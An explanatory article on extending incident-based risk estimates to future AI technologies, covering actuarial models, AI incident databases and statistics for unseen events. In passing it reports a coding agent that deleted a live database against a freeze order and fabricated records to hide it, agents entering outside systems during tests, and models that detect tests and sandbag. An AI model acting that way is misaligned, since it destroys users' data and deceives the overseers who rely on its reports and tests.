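# Adding the risk of future technologies and undiscovered algorithms to risk estimates based on past incidents

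## What a risk estimate based on past incidents measures

A risk estimate based on past incidents is a forecast of harm based on how often a technology has caused harm so far and how bad that harm was. Insurers price fire and motor cover this way. The estimate describes the technologies that produced the incidents, under the conditions of the time, so it does not directly cover a product that nobody has released or an algorithm that nobody has discovered. Analysts have no standard formula for adding those risks. Much of the recent work on this concerns artificial intelligence, where products can change within months, but cryptographers and nuclear engineers faced this problem earlier.

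### Incidents, rates and losses

An incident is an event in which a technology caused harm or nearly did, and an incident record is a collection of reported incidents. Exposure is the amount of use during which an incident could have happened, measured in units such as miles driven, user sessions, or reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The event rate is the number of events divided by the exposure or by the years of observation. Severity is the size of the harm from an event. Expected loss is the event rate multiplied by the average severity.

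In a rate calculation, "exposure" means the amount of use. Research on natural disasters uses the word differently, to mean the people and property that a hazard could reach. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, apply that second meaning to AI.

Most technical definitions of risk combine the probability of harm with its severity. Zanotti and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act defines it this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which also uses the probability and severity of harm, with the general management standard ISO 31000, which defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects.

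A single product of rate and severity hides a good deal, since a small loss every week and a ruinous one every century can have the same expected value. Insurers therefore often keep the ingredients apart, in a model called the compound Poisson process. Events arrive at random moments but at a constant average rate, and each event brings a loss of random size. The total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z1 + Z2 + ... + ZN(t)

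where N(t) is the number of events up to that time, Z1 is the loss from the first event, Z2 the loss from the next, and so on. The actuarial software paper *GEMAct* (2023) gives the general form, a random number of random losses, under the name "frequency-severity loss model". "Poisson" refers to the usual probability distribution for counts of independent events: a crash yesterday makes a crash today neither more nor less likely. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, borrow the model from insurance, cyber-insurance especially, as the starting point for their analysis of catastrophic AI risk.

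Suppose a company runs self-driving delivery vans for ten years at 2 million miles a year and has four crashes, costing $1 million, $1 million, $2 million and $8 million. The event rate is 0.4 crashes a year, or 0.2 per million miles. Average severity is $3 million, so the expected loss is 0.4 × $3 million = $1.2 million a year. Under the Poisson assumption, the chance of a year without a crash is about 67%, so most years have no losses and a few bad years account for the average. If the company triples its mileage to 6 million miles a year, it should expect 1.2 crashes and a loss of $3.6 million a year, provided each mile remains as dangerous as before.

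In the formula that Carpenter and colleagues use, the variance of the estimated rate is the rate divided by the length of observation. Here that is 0.4 / 10 = 0.04, which gives a standard error of 0.2, half the estimate itself. The severity estimate is even less certain, because one crash accounts for two thirds of all the losses. Without that crash, the expected loss would have been $0.4 million a year.

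The model also assumes that the number of events and the size of each loss are independent. *Regression for Copula-linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims* (2019) describes this as the usual assumption in the insurance literature and states that estimates of the total loss are biased when it is false. For instance, an icy winter may cause both more crashes and worse ones, and bad years will then be worse than the model predicts.

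### Stationarity

All of this arithmetic assumes stationarity, meaning that the process producing events stays the same over time. In *Radical Uncertainty*, the economist John Kay (2020) argues that past data yield checkable probabilities only where a stationary process generates the outcomes, as with the frequency of motor accidents. Growth in volume does not violate this assumption, so the estimate still holds if the same vans drive more miles, but it may not if different vans replace them.

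House fires are close to an ideal case for estimating risk from past incidents. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) uses the chance that a building will burn as its standard example of a probability that people can learn only by counting. Nobody can predict which building will burn, or deduce the proportion from first principles as one can deduce the odds of a die. But across many buildings, the losses are steady enough for insurance to turn them into a fixed cost. Knight compares them to the losses from bursting champagne bottles, which the producer can pass on in the price because a practically constant share of bottles burst. The housing stock also changes slowly, since nearly all of next year's houses are already standing. An insurer can therefore collect data faster than the risk it is measuring can change.

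Knight noted that even buildings insured against fire differ, so insurers sort them into classes and then adjust the rate by judgement. In his account, confidence that a past proportion will hold in future rests on a prior judgement that the cases differ only by chance, and the statistics cannot supply that judgement. His example of bad grouping is a comparison of American soldiers in the Philippines with the general population at home. The soldiers had a lower death rate because they differed from the general population in age and sex, among other things, not because the islands were healthier. An incident record from a technology's first users has the same weakness if later users are a different sort of people.

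Suppose the van company installs new driving software in its eleventh year. All four crashes happened under the old software, so the company can't tell from its log whether the new version is safer or will fail in ways the old one never did. A log this short also wouldn't reveal a gradual change in the crash rate. If three of the four crashes had happened in the last five years, the company might suspect that its vans were getting more dangerous, but even at a constant rate, at least three of four crashes would fall in the later half 31% of the time. The company would probably change the software again before it had logged enough crashes to be sure.

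The assumption is even less reliable for AI systems because their uses change along with their design. Zanotti and colleagues class many of them as "experimental technologies", the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's term for technologies with too little operating experience for anyone to readily judge their risks from it. The same language model can be used in medicine, finance or programming, including in ways its developers did not foresee. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had a million users within five days. Ziosi and colleagues observe that practitioners in older industries know the limits of their safeguards from long use, while some safeguards for advanced AI have no sustained record.

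The severity of incidents can change over time, as well as their frequency. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the worst losses might keep growing, or that very bad outcomes short of the worst might become more common. They use the essayist Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of treating the worst event so far as the worst possible.

A count of past incidents is probably the best evidence available for predicting next month's losses from a system that millions of people have used for a year without much change. Such counts become less reliable as forecasts cover longer periods or the technology changes faster.

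### Observed, imagined and unimagined events

When a process changes, familiar events may become more or less frequent, or new kinds of events may appear. To deal with the new kinds, Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. They call the last group *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows".

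The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, for example, requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. One scenario places a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, and specifies the wind speed and the area of contamination. No such attack has happened in any city, but an insurer can still estimate the damage because it knows which properties and workers it covers in the area.

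Nobody can give a current example of an unimagined event, because naming one requires imagining it. In the model of Carpenter and colleagues, events move only from the unimagined group towards the observed one. Nobody in the model forgets a scenario once someone has written it down, although real organisations sometimes do.

Whether an event counts as imagined also depends on how specifically one describes it. Kay recalls that *Radical Uncertainty*, his book with Mervyn King published in March 2020, told readers to expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. In that sense, a pandemic was widely anticipated. But he thinks it makes no sense to ask, before or afterwards, how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. A list with entries such as "pandemic" or "cyberattack" can look complete and still omit nearly all the detail an insurer would need to set a price.

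### Unknown numbers and unknown events

The van company may be unsure whether its true crash rate is 0.2 or 0.6 a year. More driving will reduce uncertainty about that number if conditions stay the same. The company may also be unsure what the new software could do wrong. More miles in the old vans will not help with that, because the company's list of possible events is missing an entry.

Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, such as the chance of a dice roll or a fire, and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. His example of the second kind is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The situation is so unlike any other that there are no similar cases to count. The manufacturer still makes an estimate, and even judges how good it is, but neither judgment is based on a frequency.

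The manufacturer can still say what might happen, because the larger factory will either pay or not. Under what Kay and King call radical uncertainty, "We often do not even know the kinds of things that might happen." Carpenter and colleagues use the term only for this condition, in which the list of possible events is incomplete, and reserve Knight's name for cases where people know the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Kay and King use their term more broadly, for whatever nobody can settle by looking it up or by using a known probability distribution. That includes vague and ill-defined problems, and they place most of everyday life in the wide range between calculable odds and the unimaginable.

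The incomplete list matters because ordinary probability theory requires the probabilities of a full set of non-overlapping outcomes to add up to one. An analyst can always complete the list with an entry for "anything else", but can't get the probability of that entry by counting past events.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued between the world wars that anyone without a consistent set of personal probabilities could be led into a series of attractive bets that together guarantee a loss. Milton Friedman later wrote that economists may treat people as if they attached a probability to every conceivable event. On this view, even the risk from an undiscovered algorithm has a value, which is whatever the analyst believes it to be. Kay rejects this argument, replying that sensible people decline most bets and answer "I don't know". He adds that different guesses at the same quantity do not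 form a probability distribution, however often a computer simulation repeats them. He would rather build systems with spare capacity and parts that can fail separately.

Kay's objection is a good argument against false precision, but a weaker reason to leave unknown risks out of the total. An insurer that sets a premium, or a regulator that approves a product because its expected harm is low enough, acts on some total. Leaving unknown risks out of that total amounts to setting the allowance for them at zero, which is also a made-up number.

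### The two-part form

An estimate that includes such an allowance has the general form

total risk = record term + future term

The record term is the risk an analyst infers from the incident record, such as the van company's $1.2 million a year. The future term is the risk added for technologies not yet deployed and algorithms not yet found. Carpenter and colleagues write the total risk from advanced AI as a sum over observed, imagined and unimagined events. The two-part form puts observed events in the record term and combines the other two in the future term.

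A new technology can change how often a familiar harm occurs. Fraud long predates language models, for example, but a better model might make it more common. That increase belongs in the term for future technologies, even though the record of past incidents already includes many frauds. The change can also be negative, as when new braking software prevents the kind of crashes that older vans had.

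The record term is based on incident counts, which another analyst can repeat and check against next year's incidents. The future term has to be based on scenarios, tests of what a system can do, comparisons with other technologies and expert judgement. Carpenter and colleagues concede that an underwriter who prices an imagined catastrophe cannot check the estimate against reality, so they add an error to each estimated loss. Choosing the scenarios is also hard. Ziosi and colleagues say that identifying unprecedented events systematically is an open problem in the field, partly because AI incident databases are not representative.

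The term with weaker evidence can easily account for most of the uncertainty in the total. If the van company's engineers put the future term anywhere between $0.1 million and $10 million a year, the total lies between $1.3 million and $11.2 million. Knowing the record term to the dollar would not narrow that range.

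## How AI incident records become forecasts

For AI, the record term usually starts with public databases of news reports. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Neither measures how much people use AI, so an analyst needs another source for that exposure to calculate an event rate.

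### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database accepts any event in which someone alleges that an AI system harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. The OECD distinguishes incidents, which are events in which AI led directly or indirectly to a harm on the OECD's list, from hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

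Part of the difference comes from how the two collect their material. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, mostly ones they happened to read, and human editors decide which ones describe incidents. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people. The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles from a news platform and uses language models to sort them. It groups articles in four-day windows, so a follow-up story a week later can be recorded as a second incident. It also picks up trend pieces that describe no particular event.

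Counting database entries can greatly misstate the number of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and trend pieces, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Counting entries in the AI Incident Database can instead give too low a number, because one entry can represent thousands of cases. Its 12 matches for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all from two entries, one of which concerned an OpenAI statement about its users.

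Many harms never reach either database, because somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and tell someone who will publish it. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car will probably be recorded, but a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes probably won't be if it is used in a country where few people speak English.

Compulsory reporting may eventually fill some gaps, but the new records will not simply continue the existing series. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act requires actual harm, whereas California's law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer before any harm occurs. They also note that nobody has settled whether the same failure in many deployments of one model counts as one incident or many.

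### From a count to a rate

An analyst first has to classify the incidents to pick out those involving the kind of harm in question. Language models now do much of this sorting. The categories can go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a scheme designed around the technology of ten years ago would put most of today's incidents under "other". Changing the scheme fixes this but makes new counts harder to compare with old ones.

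The next step corrects for reporting delays, which make the most recent months seem to have fewer incidents than they did. If 60% of incidents usually reach a database within three months, and 30 have arrived from a month that ended three months ago, the estimate for that month is 30 / 0.6 = 50. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting. It works as long as reports keep arriving at the usual speed, but they may slow down if journalists lose interest in a subject.

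The analyst then divides the corrected count by exposure to get a rate. To make a forecast, the analyst projects the rate, or its trend, forward and multiplies it by the expected future exposure. Some forecasters don't adjust for exposure and project the raw counts instead, so they are predicting the number of reports.

### Self-driving cars and deepfakes

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works through these steps for two kinds of incident. It uses methods from disease surveillance, where officials also have to act on late and incomplete reports. The aim is to place each kind of incident in one of six phases, which run from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control.

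Self-driving cars are close to a best case for forecasting from incident records, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues used 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dating from July 2014 to February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage figures, the monthly count was nearly flat, while incidents per million miles fell by about 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues concluded that the number of incidents reflected growth in driving rather than a decline in safety. That may be right, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant, since a trend at least that steep would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate were constant (p = 0.274).

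The researchers also checked the database against the state's collision reports and found a poor match. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded between 0 and 4 self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded between 0 and 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12. When the researchers assigned phases to each series separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Sean McGregor, who developed the AI Incident Database, co-wrote the paper, so the poor result is unlikely to reflect bias against the database.

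Abraham and colleagues think that panels of experts can do better than automatic classification. They read the reports themselves and identified three turning points in California: the first incident involving the self-driving company Waymo in 2016, the first appearance of its competitor Cruise in the record in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an incident in October 2023. To estimate the level of risk from these events, however, they assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so total mileage determines the number of incidents. This is close to the stationarity assumption, and it leaves out new kinds of failure.

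Incidents involving deepfakes, which are synthetic images, audio or video of real people, are much harder to turn into a rate because nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. Abraham and colleagues had records of 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. In place of a count of deepfakes, they used the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, on eight popular deepfake projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months to allow for people abandoning old tools, and used Google search data to correct for media attention.

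On this measure, the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, although the raw count did not surge until 2023. The result also held with the weight of stars halving every 6 or 12 months. But stars measure interest in a tool, not how much people use it, so a person who makes a hundred fakes on a commercial website adds none. If users move to a tool outside the list of eight, the estimated exposure will be too low and the estimated risk per use too high.

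Mengesha and colleagues are more cautious about this kind of harm. They classify trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams as unknown, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported.

### Forecasts to 2030

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) projects the OECD monitor's monthly counts of incidents and hazards to 2030. The data run from January 2018, when the monitor recorded about 20 a month, to October 2024. The count passed 500 a month in late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. The projection uses exponential smoothing, which gives recent months more weight than older ones.

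The resulting three scenarios differ in how well regulation works. In the worst case, the count exceeds 2,500 a month by 2030. In the average case it reaches about 1,000, and in the best case it starts to fall after 2025 and may end up below its 2024 level. The scenarios account for new kinds of AI systems only to the extent that past growth already reflects the arrival of new systems.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites annual totals from Stanford University's AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Recorded incidents therefore grew by about 56% and then 55% a year, faster than in even the worst OECD-based scenario. That scenario, a rise from 500 incidents a month at the end of 2023 to 2,500 at the start of 2030, requires growth of 31% a year, and the average scenario requires about 12%. If the growth in the Stanford series continued,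 its total for 2030 would be about nine times its total for 2025.

The two series measure different things, though. The OECD monitor's peak month in early 2024 had more than three times as many entries as the AI Index had for the whole year. The monitor's total is also hard to reconcile with the data behind the scenarios. At 500 a month, it would have added 14,500 entries in the 29 months from January 2024 to May 2026, yet it held only 14,530 incidents and hazards from all years combined. A collapse in incidents is an unlikely explanation, because Mengesha and colleagues describe the monitor's monthly counts as rising. The older series and the current one more probably count events differently. If so, a forecast of 1,000 a month is almost impossible to check, because nobody knows which events it was meant to count.

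### Falling rates and growing losses

AI incidents can increase even as the risk from each use falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans' chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those with harmful responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of harmful conversations therefore grew by two thirds, while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's figures for its own users, which the researchers applied to every chatbot. After allowing for uncertainty, they put the probability that the rate of harm fell while use rose at 59%.

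*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, makes a similar claim about advanced AI as a whole. The company works on insurance for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human supervision. It combined database entries, lawsuits and the moderation records of OpenAI and Anthropic into an index of incidents. It also built an index of usage from numbers of users and messages, business spending, and the volume of text that models process. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

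The direction of that result is fairly robust because the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two data sources. Its size is much less certain because the analysis has only three annual data points, and its incident index mixes actual harms with banned accounts, some of which represent harms the companies prevented. Trout and colleagues acknowledge these problems and claim only that usage is growing substantially faster than incidents.

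They also argue that the worst losses are growing. In their early example, from 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Lawsuits over deaths have followed.

A handful of striking cases is weak evidence about the whole distribution of losses. Still, because there are more incidents, the largest loss in a year would tend to grow even if the typical incident stayed the same. If one incident in a thousand costs more than $10 million, a year with 100 incidents has about a 10% chance of including one that expensive, and a year with 400 has a 33% chance. If AI systems also gain control over larger sums and more important decisions, as Trout and colleagues expect, incidents will also become more severe. An insurer that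 looked only at the falling rate would set aside too little money.

### The 2026 agent incidents

In 2026 several developers disclosed that AI agents had entered the computer systems of real organisations during tests. These events help test what forecasters could have predicted from the incident record up to the end of 2025.

A model fitted to that record could have predicted more incidents in total, and probably more security incidents. Cebrian and colleagues expected incidents to grow fastest in the robustness and digital security category, perhaps to more than 1,000 a month by 2030. But a forecast for such a broad category does not separate cases where a criminal uses AI to break into a company from cases where an AI agent breaks into one during a developer's own test.

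Related events had already occurred. In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Trout and colleagues describe a case in which a user told a coding agent from the software company Replit to freeze all changes. The agent deleted a live database and fabricated about 4,000 records to cover this up. The espionage campaign was deliberate misuse, while the Replit agent ignored its instructions inside a system it already had permission to use. Someone who had read about both could have imagined an agent that exceeded its instructions and entered somebody else's system. In Carpenter and colleagues' terms, people could have moved this event from the unimagined group to the imagined one before it happened. A curve fitted to monthly totals leaves out the details that would suggest such an event.

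A few direct precedents would not have improved the estimate much. Suppose a database had contained one such case from the eight years 2018 to 2025. The estimated rate would have been 0.125 a year, with a standard error just as large. It would also have averaged over years when agents capable of this barely existed. With no precedents, the estimated rate would have been zero, although statisticians can put an upper bound on the rate of events that have not yet occurred.

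Exposure would also have been hard to measure. The usage measures in the underwriting analysis mostly describe customers, but these agents were still being tested. The right denominator would have been something like the number of test runs in which an agent had both the ability and the opportunity to reach an outside system, and the public databases don't include that figure. Testing the agents' capabilities would probably have given more warning than any count of past incidents. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their method, which is more careful than simple extrapolation, will not identify new ways for AI to cause harm.

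An event also enters the record only if someone discloses it. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI like those in other high-risk industries. If a developer discovers during a test that its agent nearly got into an outside system, and tells nobody, the near miss will be missing from the record.

### Old incidents and new products

The best argument for using incident records is that they show what caused incidents as well as how many there were. Air Canada's chatbot and Google's search feature failed in much the same way, by stating false things as fact. Anyone who studied the first case had a good idea of what could go wrong in the second, but little idea of how much it might cost.

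Medicine offers a stronger example. After malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, insurers and the profession began to pool confidential claims and look for their causes. They used the findings to write safety guidelines, and some insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25% for doctors who followed them. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues report that many people consider this programme and similar efforts by insurers a major reason for the fall. The work depended on the same failures happening again, though it didn't require a forecast of the number of accidents, and anaesthesia changed far more slowly than AI does now.

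*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) tested whether past AI incidents remain informative when the products change. Its system takes a description of a new product and ranks past incidents by their relevance to the product's risks. It compares the wording of the descriptions and features such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. For a digital wallet, it picked out an incident in which chatbot users could see other people's private conversations. The products have little in common, but a wallet that stores receipts could also leak private data.

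The researchers trained RiskLens on 9,688 products and 346 incidents from May 2023 to October 2024. They compared it with a simpler method that matched descriptions by wording alone, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to judge which method had found the more relevant incident. RiskLens won 86.2% of these comparisons. It won 85.3% for a sample of 150 products from November 2024 to June 2026, even though autonomous agents had grown from 1% to 18% of the products in the collection. The comparison rules therefore kept working for at least twenty months as the market changed.

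This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to draw scenarios from old incidents, but the test was limited. GPT-4o also supplied the relevance scores that the researchers used to train the system, although its choices agreed with a human judge's in 86% of a sample of 50 comparisons. A method can win a comparison even when both matches are poor, because its match only has to be the less irrelevant one. Tang and colleagues did not test whether the newer products later failed in the ways the selected incidents suggested.

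## What statistics can say about events absent from the record

If a record contains no example of an event, statisticians can still put an upper limit on how likely the event was, and a longer record gives a tighter limit. The absence does not prove that the event is impossible. Statisticians can also estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind, or that a loss will be bigger than any so far. All these methods assume stationarity, meaning that the process producing the events does not change, so they cover only events that the existing process could have produced but happened not to.

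### The rule of three

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is at most about 3/n. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest probability at which n trials would still pass without the event at least 5% of the time, which is close to 3/n when n is above 30.

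Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None reported a patient losing a limb or dying from a damaged blood vessel, but the upper limits on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% per operation, depending on the size of the series.

Drug regulators use the rule too. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance applies it even to side effects that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is. If none of 300 trial patients had it, the rule gives an upper limit of 1%, even if the true rate is one in 100,000.

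For a continuous exposure such as mileage, the upper limit is 3 divided by the exposure. If none of the van company's crashes in 20 million miles killed anyone, the upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes is 0.15 per million miles. But that limit applies only to the old software. The new version has no upper limit before it has driven any miles, and if it then drives 100,000 miles without a fatal crash, its limit is 30 per million miles, which is 200 times higher than the old software's.

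The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed the event if it had happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm and how long it followed its patients. If an incident database records only one event in ten, an empty record gives a limit of 30/n instead of 3/n.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this reasoning to tests in which people try to make an AI model produce harmful output. If a model passes all 520 prompts in one such test, AdvBench, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.6% on its rate of harmful output. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take 3 million independent prompts with no failures.

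Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's beliefs. If the tester starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to produce harmful output for 1 prompt in 100 or for 1 in 200, then after 520 clean results the odds favour the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the two candidates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result reduces the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%, so a test of this size, though useful for common harms, is nearly useless for rare ones.

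Even these figures hold only if the prompts are independent and resemble real use. Five hundred rewordings of ten requests provide far less evidence than 500 independent trials. Kaur adds that some models can detect a test and deliberately underperform, and more prompts of the same sort would not help much then.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The rule of three gives an upper limit, which is usually much higher than a best guess. In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula for the best guess while working on the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, the probability that it occurs in the next trial is

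(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If an event has not occurred in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession estimates its probability on the next trial as 1/(n + 2). The rule assumes that, before the first trial, every probability from 0 to 1 was equally plausible. This assumption has the same effect as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much depends on that assumption. In its example, radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent replaces it, and none of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the risk at no more than 1.8%. Laplace's rule gives a best guess of 1/169, or about 0.6%, which is four times the risk of the old agent.

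Winkler and colleagues consider Laplace's starting assumption unrealistic because it implies a 50% chance that the new agent harms more than half of all patients. They start instead from the old agent's rate and assume a 95% chance that the new rate is less than five times as high. With the same 167 patients, their best guess is 0.022%, about 1/27 of Laplace's figure, which shows that the starting assumption can matter more than the data when a record contains no events.

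Starting from the old rate makes sense if the new agent works much like the old one. For a new type of AI system, that similarity may be in doubt. Laplace's rule does not depend on that similarity, but it gives strange answers for young technologies. After one year without a catastrophe, it puts the chance of one in the next year at 1 in 3. If the analyst counts twelve months instead of one year, the chance is 48%. The rule also gives the same chance for a data leak as for the collapse of the banking system, provided neither has happened yet. If a change in the technology makes the old trials irrelevant, the count of trials goes back to zero and the rule gives any event a chance of 1/2.

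Analysts sometimes use an upper limit instead of a best guess to be cautious, but this can make a real danger look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. When the rule of three was used to set an upper limit on the rate of false alarms, the chance that she was ill came out at about 2%, compared with about 5% using the authors' best guess for that rate.

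The distinction also matters for a total risk estimate. Suppose a fatal van crash costs $10 million. At 2 million miles a year, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 fatal crashes, or $3 million a year. If all crash rates are treated as equally plausible beforehand, the best guess is 0.1 crashes, or $1 million a year. Adding the $3 million to the company's expected loss of $1.2 million would mix a near-worst case with an average.

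### The Good-Turing estimate

Both of these rules require the analyst to name the event first. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, instead gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has recorded:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all events seen

Suppose a developer runs 25,000 test sessions with an AI coding agent and logs 500 failures, including 15 kinds that occurred only once. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 15/500, or 3%. This is because, if the log were shuffled, the last failure would be new only if its kind appeared nowhere else, which is true of 15 of the 500 failures. Per session, the chance of a new kind of failure is 15/25,000, or 0.06%.

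A developer will probably want to check this estimate during testing and stop once it is low enough. But someone who checks after every session will tend to stop when the estimate happens to be too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than Good-Turing bounds both with and without a correction for repeated checks.

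This estimate is about as close as statistics comes to measuring failures no one has imagined, because the developer does not have to describe the missing failures or know how many kinds there are. The result still depends on how the developer sorts failures into kinds. If deleting a customer's database and deleting a customer's backups count as one kind, fewer kinds will have occurred only once, and the estimate will fall.

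The estimate also does not measure severity. At a million sessions a month, a 0.06% chance means about 600 sessions with a kind of failure that never appeared in testing, and those failures might all be trivial or might include a ruinous one.

Li and colleagues assume that the system will face a fixed mix of tasks after release. They can adjust for tests that used a different mix if the developer knows how the two mixes differ. Under these conditions, the chance of a new kind of failure can only fall as testing continues. An update can raise it again. If the update gives the system a new tool, which it uses in 10% of sessions, the old estimate covers only the other 90%. Without further tests, the chance of a new kind of failure could be as high as about 10%.

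### Losses larger than any in the record

Insurers and flood engineers often need the probability of an event larger than any they have seen. They fit a curve to the largest recorded events (the tail) and extend it to larger ones. This works if the same process produces both.

Clauset and Woodard (2013) used this method in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* to examine whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. Their data covered 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They set the threshold at 2,749 deaths, the reported toll in New York, and removed that attack from the data before fitting the curve. The largest remaining attack, in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people, so they had to extrapolate the curve to more than five times the largest remaining death toll.

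One of their curves was a power law. Among attacks that killed at least 10 people, the fraction that killed at least x was approximately

(x / 10)^−1.4

An attack ten times as deadly as another is about 25 times as rare. Among attacks with at least 10 deaths, the expected fraction with at least 2,749 is 0.000385, or about 1 in 2,600. The record contained 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths, so the expected number with at least 2,749 was 994 × 0.000385 = 0.38. The chance of at least one was 1 − e^−0.38, or about 32%.

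The full method also allows for uncertainty in the fit. Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 random samples from the recorded attacks, fitted a curve to each sample and averaged the resulting probabilities. They repeated this with two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, whose tails eventually fall faster than a power law. The data were not enough to determine which of the three was right. Clauset and Woodard also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021 under three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks per year.

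| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval | Forecast for 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 20–41% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

When Clauset and Woodard also let the data determine where the tail began, the power-law estimate rose to 35%, with an interval of 18 to 67%. Their main range for the historical probability is therefore 11 to 35%. An attack of that size was not extremely unlikely, but the record is too limited to estimate its probability to within a factor of three. A second database with a broader definition of terrorism gave 53%, with an interval of 12 to 85%.

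The assumed number of attacks matters even more than the choice of curve. That number is also hard to predict, since the annual count rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Severity was steadier, with about 8% of deadly attacks killing at least 10 people throughout the decade to 2007, which gives some support to treating the severity distribution as stationary. Clauset and Woodard still doubt that it will stay the same in the long run, partly because technology changes.

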